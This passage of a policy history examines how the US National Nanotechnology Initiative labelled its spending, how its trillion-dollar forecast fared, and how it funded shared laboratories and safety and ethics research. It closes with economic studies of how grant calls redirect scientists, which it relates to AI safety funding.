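At the NSF the reported amount has fallen:

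| Fiscal year | All agencies | NSF | NSF's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, without the vaccine agency | $2,068 million | $621 million | 30% |
| 2024 | $2,248 million | $453 million | 20% |
| 2025, estimated | $2,122 million | $404 million | 19% |
| 2026, requested | $1,449 million | $131 million | 9% |

The NSF may have funded less nanoscale research, or its staff may have classified less of it as nanotechnology. The budget tables don't show which. Congress gave the NSF more than twice what the White House requested for 2026, so the agency will probably spend more on nanotechnology than the $131 million in the request.

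Outside advisers encouraged a loose definition of nanotechnology from the start. In *Important Areas for Investment*, a chapter of their 2002 review, the National Academies urged officials to choose projects for the promise of the science and not by "rigid definitions of the nanoscale". This was sensible advice for picking research, because useful devices often need larger parts, but it made the spending total a poor measure of how much the programme had changed.

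### New research and new labels

The field was growing before the Initiative began. According to PCAST's *The Seventh Assessment of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2023), a review by the president's outside science advisers, the NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) each funded 100 or fewer nanotechnology projects a year in the late 1980s, and the number rose to about 400 or 500 a year during the 1990s. Some of the growth after 2001 would presumably have happened without the Initiative.

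Shapira and Wang used a broad definition of nanotechnology to search a large database of journals and found more than 91,500 articles published between August 2008 and July 2009, almost four times as many as in 1998. The database had recently begun to record funding acknowledgements, so they could match papers to funders. About 67 per cent of the papers acknowledged a funder. The NSF had supported 6,700 of them, more than any other funder except China's main science agency.

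An acknowledgement shows only that a grant helped to pay for a paper. A chemist who won a nanotechnology grant to keep studying the same catalyst particles is counted the same as one who had switched from another subject. *Funding acknowledgement analysis*, a more technical paper from the same project, points out that the method also misses some public money, since authors who acknowledge no funder may rely on their institution's core budget.

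Shapira and Wang also compared funders by the share of their papers that received at least five citations within a year. Funders that concentrated their money in fewer institutions tended to do worse, and the researchers suggested that wider competition might lead to better choices. But differences between countries could produce the same pattern. The rate was 11.4 per cent for the NSF and 4.7 per cent for China's main science agency, and these funders differ in much more than how widely they spread their grants. Wang and Shapira (2015), in *Is There a Relationship between Research Sponsorship and Publication Impact*, found that grant-funded nanotechnology papers received more citations and appeared in higher-ranked journals. This may be because grants improve research, but funders also try to pick the strongest researchers.

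All such counts depend on the search terms. A search for words beginning with "nano" would catch a paper that times a laser pulse in nanoseconds, or one on sodium nitrate, whose formula is NaNO3. It would miss a paper on very small catalyst particles if the paper never used such a word. PCAST's keyword search found about 6,000 papers with an American author in 2005 and over 180,000 in 2018. Shapira and Wang's figures imply about 21,000 American papers in 2008–09. PCAST's search was most likely broader than theirs. If both counts measured the same thing, American output grew more than eightfold in the following decade, while the number of NSF projects stayed fairly level from 2011.

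Interviews give better evidence that relabelling happened, but they don't show how common it was. For *Toxicology as a nanoscience*, Kurath and Maasen (2006) interviewed 15 leading scientists in Europe and the United States who studied the health effects of tiny particles. Their speciality had grown out of research on hazards such as asbestos and coal dust. Some wanted to found a new discipline called nanotoxicology, while others wanted to keep the old and new research separate. Kurath and Maasen concluded that the field was entering nanoscience while continuing its previous research and defining its topics only vaguely.

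Companies used the word even more freely. Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley, in *Hedging Your Bets*, interviewed 59 executives at 51 firms between 2004 and 2006, and checked the firms' products and technical documents for work at 1 to 100 nanometres. All the firms had some public association with nanotechnology, but 20 did no work at that scale. Among executives of firms without the capability, 25 per cent claimed the label and another 46 per cent hedged, using it with some audiences and avoiding it with others. One chief executive used the company's full name, which contained "nano", when she wanted publicity, and its initials when she did not want the association.

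Other executives had real nanotechnology but avoided the word. Among firms with nanotechnology capability, only 46 per cent of executives consistently claimed the label. One kept "nano" out of his company's name because he thought it would suggest a lack of commercially valuable products. The researchers found no statistically significant link between a firm's capability and its executives' use of the label. They did so few interviews that they could easily have missed a moderate link, and they recruited two-thirds of the firms through referrals. An earlier, larger study by Woolley, which they cite, found that only 298 of 1,682 firms in five nanotechnology directories had the capability.

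Money seems to have driven much of the change in how nanotechnology was defined. Grodal (2018), in *Field Expansion and Contraction*, followed five groups from the early 1980s to 2005. In Grodal's account, futurists and government officials at first welcomed a broad definition because it brought in money and attention. The money then attracted scientists, entrepreneurs and service firms with weaker ties to the field, and some of them stretched the definition further. The futurists and officials grew worried about their own identity and funding, and tried to narrow the definition and keep others out.

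Nobody has produced a reliable estimate of how much nanotechnology research was relabelled existing work. Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) thought that opportunism "almost certainly" explained some of the spread of "nano" through titles and grant proposals from the early 1990s, but they also pointed out that new instruments and ideas had made new kinds of research possible. Both explanations are plausible, and both could apply to a single project. A chemist might use a nanotechnology grant to buy time on a better microscope, then study a familiar catalyst in a way that nobody could before.

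### How promises become obligations

To sell the programme, its promoters called nanotechnology the "next industrial revolution" and compared its likely effects to those of electricity and antibiotics, according to Physics Today's *The larger world of nano*.

The best-known account of what happens after such promises is the hype cycle, which the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. In this model, a breakthrough attracts attention and expectations climb to a peak. Early products disappoint, and interest collapses into a trough. The surviving firms then learn what the technology is good for, expectations partly recover, and ordinary customers start to buy.

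Many technologies do not follow this curve. In 2013 the sociologist Harro van Lente and two colleagues compared internet telephone calls, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that their patterns of hype differed greatly. In 2016 Michael Mullany, a venture investor, reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies back to 2000. Of more than 200 technologies, only a handful had moved through the stages roughly as predicted, and more than 50 had appeared in only one year's chart. The charts record the opinions of Gartner's analysts, so Mullany's review is a more direct test of the analysts' consistency than of how the technologies developed.

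Federal nanotechnology budgets fit Gartner's curve badly. According to PCAST, they rose quickly until 2010 and have not fallen below $1.5 billion a year since 2008. Some executives dropped the nanotechnology label, which suggests that companies' enthusiasm varied more. Gartner's model is hard to refute because it does not specify whether budgets, headlines or share prices should follow the curve.

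Van Lente had given a more useful account in 1993, in which researchers promise that a technology will do something valuable, partly to win support. If funders accept the promise, they set up programmes, budgets and deadlines. The researchers then have to deliver, because other people have staked money and reputations on the promise. Mads Borup, van Lente and two other researchers surveyed this "sociology of expectations" in 2006. They emphasised that a shared expectation can help bring about the future it describes, because it leads scientists, companies and governments to invest when each might otherwise wait for the others.

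Selin (2006) argued that ideas about good timing constrain new technologies such as nanotechnology. An investor can plan around a product expected in five years, but a factory expected in fifty sounds like fiction, so promoters have a reason to emphasise whatever seems closest.

The Initiative's history follows van Lente's sequence fairly well. Other governments accepted the promise and feared being left behind, and Shapira and Wang counted more than 60 countries with national programmes by 2010. The 2003 Act turned the American promise into duties, including annual reports to Congress and regular outside reviews, and the Initiative made commercialisation one of its official goals. The share of its spending on applications, devices and systems rose from under 24 per cent in 2016 to over 38 per cent in 2024. Officials attribute the change to a maturing technology, which is probably partly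 right, but a programme that has promised an industrial revolution also needs to show products.

Granqvist and Laurila, who studied American nanotechnology from 1986 to 2005, found that building on ideas from popular culture also made the science "particularly vulnerable to external interventions". Researchers had benefited from public excitement about tiny machines, but they could not easily control what the public, politicians or novelists did with the idea.

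### A trillion dollars by 2015

The programme's most repeated economic promise began as a forecast in a 2001 report edited by Roco and William Bainbridge, a sociologist at the NSF. The report projected that the worldwide market for nanotechnology products would reach about $1 trillion a year within 10 to 15 years, based on industry experts' estimates for each sector. The largest were $340 billion for materials, $300 billion for electronics, $180 billion for pharmaceuticals, $100 billion for chemical manufacturing and $70 billion for aerospace, which together come to $990 billion.

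These estimates mostly counted the full price of products that would depend on nanotechnology. The pharmaceutical figure, for instance, was based on the assumption that about half of all drug production would depend on it. If a manufacturer puts $20 of nanoparticle-strengthened plastic into a $30,000 car, a forecaster who counts finished products can record $30,000, while one who counts nanomaterials records $20.

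Measured by revenue from products containing nanotechnology, the forecast came true early. Lux Research, a consultancy that had itself predicted $2.6 trillion by 2014, estimated this revenue at $339 billion worldwide in 2010, $731 billion in 2012 and over $1 trillion in 2013. The NSF and the Initiative's coordination office helped pay for that study. BCC Research, another market-research firm, used a much narrower definition and valued the nanotechnology market at about $26 billion in 2014, roughly one thirty-eighth of the forecast.

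The gap was similar in the United States. PCAST reported that just over 3,700 self-described nanotechnology companies had $42 billion in revenue in 2017 and employed more than 171,000 people. These figures exclude large manufacturers for which nanotechnology is only part of the business, such as most chipmakers.

Even the broad figure is weak evidence of the Initiative's effect, as the example of chips shows. Manufacturers had been shrinking transistors for decades under their own industry plans, and in the early 2000s the smallest parts of leading chips fell below 100 nanometres, so the chips met the official definition of nanotechnology. World semiconductor sales were about $335 billion in 2015, enough to meet the forecast for electronics even if the Initiative had never existed.

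The original forecast did not separate sales that public research would cause from sales that would happen anyway, so it was nearly useless for judging a budget, though it helped in winning one. According to Georgia Tech, Shapira said in 2010 that the revolutionary advances were still to come, but that companies were starting to sell a wide range of products improved by nanoscale science.

### Laboratories, students and products

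The Initiative's strongest claim to credit is in shared laboratories. A machine that draws patterns a few nanometres wide can cost millions of dollars, far more than a professor's average grant would cover. Before the Initiative, the NSF supported a network of five university sites where outsiders could use such equipment. The National Academies found in 2002 that these sites mostly suited standard chipmaking. Stanford's equipment, for example, could take only the materials used in ordinary chips, which shut out many researchers who wanted to combine electronics with biology.

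The NSF's later network had 16 main sites. Researchers used them for nearly a million hours in fiscal 2022, and people from outside the network used a quarter of that time, according to PCAST. The Department of Energy built its own research centres at national laboratories, where scientists submit proposals for access and reviewers choose among them. It would have been hard to pay for these facilities with individual grants. In 2024 the agencies spent $251 million on infrastructure and instruments, 11 per cent of the Initiative's total.

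*Nano-Bio-Genesis* describes money and equipment concentrated at selected institutions, while researchers elsewhere had only ordinary grants and no comparable facilities. This is hard to reconcile with Smalley's assurance to Congress in 1999 that nanotechnology was small science whose money would spread across the country.

Training is harder to assess. The agencies classified only $27 million, about 1 per cent of the total, as education and workforce spending in 2024, but research grants also pay for doctoral students. PCAST argued that students need practice working across disciplines because chemists, biologists and engineers often do not understand one another's technical vocabulary. Its report does not include the number of students the Initiative added to the field, or what they would have studied otherwise.

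Some discoveries can be traced to particular grants. In 2018 a group led by Pablo Jarillo-Herrero at MIT showed that two sheets of carbon, each one atom thick, can conduct electricity without resistance if one is rotated slightly relative to the other. NSF-funded centres and shared facilities provided essential support, and the result opened a new area of physics.

Broader claims about the Initiative's achievements are less well supported. PCAST lists six Nobel prizes among the achievements of nanotechnology research, but one is Smalley's from 1996, before the Initiative existed. Another, the 2007 physics prize, recognized a discovery that researchers in France and Germany made in 1988. PCAST also calls the Initiative a driving force behind mRNA vaccines. Public money for nanoscale medicine surely helped, but so did decades of earlier research on fatty particles, private investment and the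 government's promise to buy the vaccines in advance. In an appendix, PCAST describes the development of nanomedicines as "underwhelming" compared with the hopes of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

### What the reviewers could measure

The National Academies and PCAST had each reviewed the National Nanotechnology Initiative six times before PCAST began its 2023 assessment. Each review can cost $1.5 million to $2 million.

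PCAST used data on spending, projects and papers to assess whether nanotechnology had become a mature field. It could follow individual projects only at the NSF and NIH because no public data cover every agency's projects. It treated the levelling-off of spending as a sign of maturity, although spending also levels off when politicians lose interest or agencies turn to newer subjects. In interviews with officials from 12 agencies, many said they valued the Initiative chiefly because it brought together agencies that would otherwise have had little contact. But these officials worked for agencies that took part in the Initiative, and they were not well placed to judge what American science would have looked like without it.

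PCAST did not compare similar scientists who did and did not receive nanotechnology grants, which might have shown what the programme changed. Seventeen years after the first budget, Gorsuch and Link (2018), in *Nanotechnology*, were still calling for research on how to evaluate the social benefits of public spending on nanotechnology. Without such a method, PCAST could show that the field had grown and that people used the laboratories, but not how much of the growth the Initiative had caused or whether the money would have done more good elsewhere.

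PCAST's main recommendation in 2023 was that the president and Congress end or substantially revise the 2003 Act. It argued that the Initiative had succeeded and that a mature field no longer needed so much management. Agencies had largely stopped asking for nanotechnology as such. They were more likely to ask for a better battery or a lighter heat shield and let applicants propose nanotechnology as a way to make one. PCAST wanted to keep the committee that coordinates the agencies and expand training, but suggested dropping the compulsory reviews and the annual budget report.

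The next review, the National Academies' *Securing U.S. Nanotechnology Leadership Through Renewed and Expanded Infrastructure* (2025), recommended that Congress direct the programme towards renewing and expanding shared laboratories. The Academies proposed renaming it the National Nanotechnology Infrastructure, which would keep the initials. They also recommended a public map of the available equipment and a study of the cost of keeping that equipment up to date.

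As of April 2026 the Act was still in force and the Academies' proposals were under consideration. The annual report that PCAST had suggested ending appeared that month. It presents nanotechnology largely as a foundation for the administration's newer priorities, including artificial intelligence, quantum technology and semiconductors. Its budget request would cut the Initiative's funding by about a third from the 2025 level. The NSF, where Roco had started the programme, would lose two-thirds of its nanotechnology money, while the defence department's share would grow.

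## Safety and social research inside a programme built to promote the technology, 1990–2026

The 2003 Act that established the Initiative in law also required it to address "ethical, legal, environmental, and other appropriate societal concerns". The same group of agencies therefore had to both promote nanotechnology and look for its dangers. Officials in that position know the technology well and can fund safety work early, but bad news about the technology threatens their own budgets. The US government had already tried a similar arrangement in human genetics.

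### The Genome Project's five per cent

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and set out to read all of human DNA. James Watson, its first director at the NIH, announced in 1988 that part of the budget would pay for research on the project's effects on society. Geneticists had a particular reason to worry, because American states had once sterilised people by force in the name of eugenics. Employers and insurers might also turn away people whose genes suggested a future illness.

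*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) describes how the funding for this research developed. The NIH genome centre first reserved 3 per cent of its budget and raised the share to 5 per cent in 1991. The Department of Energy, the project's other American sponsor, set aside 3 per cent after Al Gore, then a senator, challenged one of its officials at a hearing. In 1993 Congress made 5 per cent the legal minimum at the NIH centre.

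By September 1991 the centre had funded 25 grants and ten conferences. Researchers studied genetic privacy, how insurers and employers used test results, patient counselling, patents and the history of eugenics. Annual spending grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $22 million in 2020, when 18 per cent went on training. Scholars had written almost nothing about the social effects of genome research before the programme, so the reserved share largely created the field.

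Critics doubted that this research affected decisions. In 1992 a House committee noted that the programme mainly supported academic research, and proposed a separate advisory commission. A working group attached to the programme came closer to making policy, with task forces on insurance and privacy. But in 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for a book on behavioural genetics. Its chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned and accused the genome centre of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied silencing the group but said its autonomy needed limits because it was not a free-standing commission. After an outside review that Collins had helped to commission, the remaining members also resigned. The advisers who followed had a narrower job, mostly reviewing grants and suggesting priorities.

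Andrews, who had fallen out with the project's leaders, also reported hearing Watson say that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". That is one person's recollection, and the programme's later record is better than the remark implies. Dolan and colleagues credit its research with contributing to a 2008 law against genetic discrimination, to better consent forms, and to the evidence behind the Supreme Court's rejection of patents on natural DNA. Dolan works at a centre that the programme funds, and laws and court rulings have many causes, so it is hard to say how much credit the programme deserves. These outcomes are rules about how to do genetic research and use its results, and they did not change which genetic research the government paid for.

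The reserved money also influenced ethics researchers. Some bioethicists feared that the money would draw colleagues away from other urgent problems in medicine and make them reluctant to criticise the project that paid them. A review in 2000 found that very few of the grants were for legal, philosophical or economic studies, and suggested that the NIH's standard research grant might be the reason.

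### What the nanotechnology agencies spent on safety

Nanotechnology raised more familiar safety questions, because workers and customers might breathe in or swallow the particles. A material that is harmless in lumps may react differently in the lungs as nanoparticles, because a larger share of its atoms are at the surface. Early studies suggested that size, surface area and surface chemistry might help predict how toxic a particle is, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *A look back at the NNI’s interagency nanoEHS research collaboration*.

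Congress set no minimum share for this research. Sargent (2014) compiled the agencies' figures for 2007 to 2015 in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, gave the 2006 figure in a 2012 report, and the National Science and Technology Council published the latest figures.

| Fiscal year | Safety research | Share of the Initiative's total |
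|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $38 million | 2.8% |
| 2007 | $48 million | 3.4% |
| 2008 | $68 million | 4.4% |
| 2009, without stimulus money | $75 million | 4.4% |
| 2010 | $90 million | 4.7% |
| 2011 | $88 million | 4.8% |
| 2012 | $110 million | 5.9% |
| 2013 | $115 million | 7.4% |
| 2014, estimated | $113 million | 7.4% |
| 2015, requested | $112 million | 7.3% |
| 2024, including ethics | $54 million | 2.4% |
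| 2025, estimated, including ethics | $49 million | 2.3% |
| 2026, requested, including ethics | $16 million | 1.1% |

The safety share rose sharply in 2013, mainly because total spending shrank. Safety spending grew by $5 million that year, while the defence department reported spending $256 million less on nanotechnology research of all kinds. The White House's *Supporting the Responsible Development of Nanotechnology* (2016) put the safety share at about 10 per cent. That higher figure apparently includes safety work within other parts of the Initiative, which a similar estimate in the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Nanotechnology 101* also counts.

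Officials also disagreed about what to compare the safety budget with. In EHS Today's *Official*, the federal official Merzbacher argues that it should be compared with spending on nanomaterials research, about $250 million a year, because nanoelectronics poses little risk to health. By that measure, the 2006 share was about 15 per cent rather than 2.8 per cent. Her point is reasonable for toxicology, though electronic devices also contain nanomaterials, and people eventually throw the devices away.

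Some of the money came from other safety research. John Howard, who directed the government's institute for workplace safety, told the same publication that the institute took its $3 million for nanotechnology from its existing budget. "We've chosen not to do something and to do nano," he said.

The total also included research that was not mainly about safety. When GAO auditors examined 236 projects that seven agencies had reported as safety research for 2010, they could not establish that 43 were primarily about risks. Some of these used nanotechnology to clean up pollution, detect germs or improve medical images. The 43 projects accounted for $15.5 million of the $91.4 million reported. The NSF funded 20 of them, worth $10 million, or over a third of the money it reported as safety research. NSF officials said they counted projects with some relevance to safety. The agency applied this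 label after making the grants, so the researchers may have described their work accurately.

### A strategy made of existing projects

In February 2008 the agencies published a joint strategy for safety research. That December a National Research Council committee concluded that it was not a strategy. *Evaluation of the Federal Strategy*, a chapter of the committee's review, found that the agencies had named 25 research needs but had set no goals, estimated no costs and made nobody responsible for results. To show that work was under way, the agencies had listed 246 projects from 2006, most of which dealt with basic nanoscience or applications. Carolyn Cairns of Consumers Union, a consumer group, told the committee that the document resembled a "laundry list of ad hoc projects".

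The committee thought the Initiative's structure made this result likely. The working group that wrote the strategy had no money of its own and no authority over its 18 member agencies. Each agency had an interest in showing that its current projects were useful, so it tended to choose research that suited its existing capabilities. The committee wanted agencies to choose research based on what the country needed.

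The committee also warned that people might see a conflict of interest in having the Initiative both promote nanotechnology and investigate its risks. The agencies had given people reason to think so by writing that they should not fill gaps in safety research at the expense of broad fundamental research. The committee thought safety research could be part of developing the technology well, but it wanted somebody separately accountable for it. It pointed to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. The comparison is imperfect because the Initiative did not license products, so its conflict of interest was more likely to leave regulators without enough evidence than to put a dangerous product on sale.

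The agencies replied in February 2009 with the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *Statement in Response to NRC Report*. They objected that the committee had concentrated on one document and had judged a broad strategy as if it were an implementation plan. They also pointed out that safety spending had nearly doubled since 2005. This increase answered the suggestion that the agencies did not care about safety, but not the complaint that nobody was in charge. The agencies promised to develop an implementation plan.

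Industry wanted more safety research too. In the Environmental Defense Fund's *National Research Council*, a joint response to the review, BASF, DuPont and two environmental groups said they had been urging the government for three years to pay more attention to risks. The signatories also included the NanoBusiness Alliance, the trade group that Drexler's supporters blamed for removing molecular manufacturing from the 2003 feasibility study. Its members had a commercial reason to find out whether their materials were toxic, because unanswered questions could put off customers and lead to stricter rules.

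The agencies issued a new strategy in 2011, after workshops with companies, academics and environmental groups. GAO auditors found that it still had no targets or deadlines for measuring progress, and that it did not adequately estimate costs. The National Research Council, working outside the Initiative, published a separate plan in 2012 at the Environmental Protection Agency's request. *A Research Strategy for Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects of Engineered Nanomaterials* proposed a research agenda with short-term and long-term priorities, estimated the resources it would need and explained how to judge progress. It also repeated the call to separate authority over safety research from the job of promoting the technology.

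The 2012 strategy gave researchers and officials a standard for judging the federal work, but it did not change who controlled the money. The agencies kept the six research areas from their 2011 document. A bill to create a separate authority for safety research inside the Initiative had already failed to become law. The National Research Council's follow-up study, *Research Progress on Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects of Engineered Nanomaterials*, found that funding and publications had grown but that uncertainty about the risks persisted.

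The research did have practical results. In 2013 the workplace safety institute recommended a voluntary limit on workers' exposure to carbon nanotubes of one microgram per cubic metre of air, averaged over a shift. More recently, scientists at the institute adapted their carbon nanotube methods to identify tiny plastic particles in human tissue.

### Social scientists in the laboratory

In 2005 the NSF funded two centres to study nanotechnology's place in society. Arizona State University received $6.2 million over five years and the University of California, Santa Barbara, received $5 million. The two grants together came to about $2.2 million a year, or 0.16 per cent of the Initiative's 2007 budget.

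The Santa Barbara centre, under the anthropologist Barbara Herr Harthorn, studied the history of nanotechnology, its development in other countries and public views of its risks. Arizona State's, under the political scientist David Guston, tried to influence research while it was under way. Guston and Daniel Sarewitz had proposed a method for this, real-time technology assessment, in 2002. Older assessments typically gave politicians a report on a technology that was already taking shape. Under the new method, social scientists would work alongside the laboratories. They would study earlier technologies for comparison, map who was researching what, and track how the opinions of scientists and the public changed. They would then develop scenarios of possible products, discuss them with scientists and citizens, and report the results to the researchers. Philip Shapira's group at Georgia Tech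 did much of the mapping, including counts of papers and funders.

Anticipatory governance is the broader aim of preparing a society to manage a technology while it is still easy to change. Guston's group divided it into foresight, public engagement and the integration of social questions into laboratory work. Foresight meant considering several plausible futures without predicting which would happen. For example, the centre wrote short descriptions of imaginary products, such as a chip that feeds information into the brain, and asked scientists whether they were technically plausible. Other people could then discuss whether they wanted such products. In 2008 the centre brought together 74 citizens at six sites to spend a month learning about technologies that enhance human abilities. They questioned experts online and wrote recommendations, which no agency had to follow.

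Erik Fisher, who later joined Arizona State, tested the third part in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. For 12 weeks he met researchers regularly to discuss decisions they were making. He asked what opportunity or problem they faced, what they were taking into account, what alternatives they had and what might result. A student choosing a catalyst for making nanotubes might talk first about yield and then, when asked for alternatives, consider which catalyst was safer to handle. Fisher reported that the conversations helped researchers see options they had overlooked and led them to change their experiments and safety practices. From 2009 he coordinated similar studies in about 20 laboratories in several countries.

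These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The people who asked the questions also reported the effects, and they worked in laboratories that had agreed to take part. Most of the changes they described were in how researchers carried out projects they had already chosen. Those changes may still be worth having, since a visiting social scientist costs little compared with a laboratory.

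### Did public engagement prevent a backlash?

In 2023 Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley, both of Arizona State, argued in *Nature Nanotechnology* and in an article for The Conversation that AI developers should learn from this history. Protesters had opposed genetically modified crops, and many people in nanotechnology feared the same treatment. Environmental groups objected to nanotechnology, and extremists bombed researchers. In Maynard and Dudley's account, nanotechnology did well because it brought in a wide range of people early, including many with no technical expertise, and worked with them on standards and on health, environmental and social problems. They contrast this with AI in 2023, when the White House was consulting company chiefs and Senate hearings favoured technical experts. They conclude that people who do not understand how a technology works can still understand what it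 may do to them, and should help to shape it from the start.

Maynard co-chaired the federal working group on nanotechnology's risks, so he knows this work directly, but he is also judging efforts he helped to lead. Nanotechnology may have avoided a backlash because few people noticed it. In 2009 Terre Satterfield, Harthorn and colleagues combined 22 public surveys and found that over half of respondents knew nothing about nanotechnology. Three times as many people thought its benefits outweighed its risks as thought the opposite, and 44 per cent were unsure. Most nanotechnology products were improved versions of ordinary goods, and some companies avoided the word "nanotechnology". Sunscreen that goes on clear also has an obvious benefit for buyers, whereas early genetically modified crops mainly helped farmers.

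Two events also cast doubt on the idea that public engagement prevented a backlash. In 2006 about 100 people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. Investigators found that it contained no nanoparticles, and no wider backlash followed, although few customers can have known about any engagement programme. In France, the government organised a national debate on nanotechnology in 2009 and 2010. Protesters disrupted several meetings, and the debate gave opponents a public platform they might not otherwise have had.

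The 74 citizens were far too few to change national opinion, but engagement may still have helped, because regular contact between companies, officials and environmental groups could have removed reasons to start a campaign. DuPont and the Environmental Defense Fund, for example, had less to fight about in public when they were jointly asking for more toxicology. Maynard and Dudley's claim remains plausible but unproven, because there is no comparable country where nanotechnology developed similarly without such contact.

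Low public awareness may have protected nanotechnology, but it will not protect AI, because people talk to chatbots directly and already have opinions about them. This makes consulting the public more urgent, but it also makes nanotechnology a poor guide to whether consultation will work.

### After the centres

NSF support for both centres ended in the second half of the 2010s, after roughly a decade. The Santa Barbara centre wound down. Arizona State had by then created a School for the Future of Innovation in Society, with Guston as its founding director, so some of its centre's people and methods outlasted the grant.

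Social research also became harder to find in the federal accounts. Until 2012 the agencies reported it together with education, in a category that received $42 million that year. Sargent shows that a 2014 reorganisation moved it into foundational research, alongside physics and chemistry. Officials now group ethics with safety under "responsible development".

Spending under the heading of responsible development in 2024 was less than half of what the agencies had reported for safety alone in 2013. Part of the fall comes from how agencies classify their research. Food and Drug Administration officials told GAO auditors that they counted all of their nanotechnology research on regulation as safety work, but in 2024 the agency placed only $1.7 million of its $12.4 million under responsible development. Part also comes from real cuts, such as the fall in the Environmental Protection Agency's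 nanotechnology budget from $15.5 million in 2014 to $4.3 million in 2024. Much of the remaining work concerns particles that nobody makes on purpose, such as plastic fragments and wildfire smoke.

The genome institute still spends slightly more on social research than the 5 per cent minimum that Congress set in 1993, and it spent $23 million in 2021. Nanotechnology safety research has no such minimum. For 2026 the White House requested $15.5 million for responsible development, less than a third of the 2025 estimate. It requested nothing for nanotechnology research at the workplace safety institute, which had spent $10.5 million on it in 2024.

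## What studies have measured about funders steering science, 2011–2026

Nobody compared the scientists who won nanotechnology grants with similar scientists who did not, so the Initiative's reviewers could not say how much research it had redirected. Economists have made such comparisons elsewhere, mostly at the NIH, which keeps records of rejected applicants and its review panels' scores. Their results are relevant to how much a science agency would have to pay to move researchers into AI safety, and to whether panels can choose well in a field with few qualified reviewers.

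### The price of a new direction

The NIH runs open competitions, in which scientists propose whatever they like, and targeted calls, which set aside perhaps $2 million or $3 million for a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, used the targeted calls to estimate what it costs to redirect a scientist. Myers measured how closely each call resembled each scientist's published work, then looked at who applied. The data covered about 140,000 scientists and 20 million scientist-call pairs. On average, about one scientist in 1,800 applied to any given call.

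A scientist deciding whether to apply for a grant weighs the money against the trouble of changing direction. If many scientists pass over a larger grant on an unfamiliar subject and apply for a smaller one close to their own work, their choices show how much money would make up for the unfamiliarity. Myers's elasticity measures how far scientists will move from their past work for a given increase in funding, if they expect the same number of competitors. Myers had to allow for competition because a larger grant also attracts more applicants, which makes it worth less to each of them.

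In an appendix, Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a very similar next project. The average NIH applicant moves a little further, about as far as testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. The gap between the dengue project and the HIV-like one is one standard deviation, and most outsiders would hardly notice it. Yet the NIH would have to offer about four times the expected funding to make the virologist as willing to do the HIV-like project as the dengue one. An early abstract of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the extra cost at $1 million a year, which implies a starting point of about $333,000 a year.

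At the same ratio, grants in the hypothetical $20 million NSF programme would be four times the average, or $769,600 a year. Each would total about $2.3 million over three years, so the programme could make eight awards instead of 34. But expected funding also depends on the odds of winning. A programme that funded 72 per cent of its applicants, compared with the NSF's usual 18 per cent, would quadruple expected funding without larger grants. The success rate might be that high in a small field simply because few people apply.

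Scientists' decisions to apply depended much more on how similar a call was to their existing work than on how much money it offered. A one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised the chance of applying three to six times as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in money, depending on how Myers measured similarity. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1 per cent of scientists closest to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A call for AI safety research would therefore mostly attract people who already work on something similar, such as software verification or the reliability of image recognition.

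Winning a grant changed what scientists published. Two applications with equal scores may go to different NIH institutes, and one institute may still have money when the other has run out, so Myers could compare winners and losers with equally good proposals. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers 2019), a summary for general readers, reports that the winners published more and that their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four or five years. Myers also estimated that a 30 per cent change in a scientist's work would take about $4 million, more than any common NIH grant provides. However, the published study suggests that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

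*Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) also compared funded projects with the papers they produced, in health programmes run by the European Union and the NIH. The funders' strategies clearly changed the projects they supported, but the resulting publications changed only moderately. This gap could arise because researchers relabelled existing work, as happened in some nanotechnology research, or because they sincerely tried something new and found that only the familiar part worked.

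Myers's estimates may be too high for a subject that scientists already find attractive. NIH staff said they often used targeted calls for subjects in which the agency had no active grants, presumably in some cases because few people wanted to work on them. The study does not test whether panels suit a young field, since the NIH used panels for both kinds of competition.

### The NSF's Big Ideas

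In 2016 the NSF announced ten "Big Ideas". Six were research subjects, including the Arctic, quantum physics and the future of work. The other four were ways of supporting research, such as paying for medium-sized equipment. The agency planned to invest $30 million in each in 2019. By its budget request for 2024, the agency no longer listed the Big Ideas in its accounts.

In *The Future of Worker Enhancement* (2025), Bainbridge, the sociologist who co-edited the report with the trillion-dollar nanotechnology forecast, examined the grants made under the future-of-work idea. As with the nanotechnology totals, the figures depend on how grants are labelled. NSF records connect about $311 million in grants to the idea between 2017 and 2023, but other programmes paid for $127 million of that, or 41 per cent, and marked those grants with the idea's reference code. The materials research division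 accounted for $41 million of the $127 million, although it was not officially involved. It had put the code on two ordinary projects and three large research centres that also carried several other codes.

The call for the main competitions asked for research on workers' well-being and quality of life as well as on economic competitiveness. Bainbridge found that much of the work aimed to make workers more productive through training, robots or AI, and that very little examined whether employers might use AI to harm them. The directorate for social and behavioural sciences supplied $31 million of the $152 million in these competitions, and most of the rest came from computing, engineering and education. Existing departments seem to have interpreted a broad priority according to their own specialities.

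Bainbridge's study describes grants but does not test their effects. It had no comparison group, and Bainbridge used ChatGPT to summarise some of the grant abstracts. ChatGPT's replies to a question about AI's harm to workers were so similar for two different directorates that Bainbridge suspected they reflected its developer's values. The study therefore does not show how well panels served the Big Ideas.

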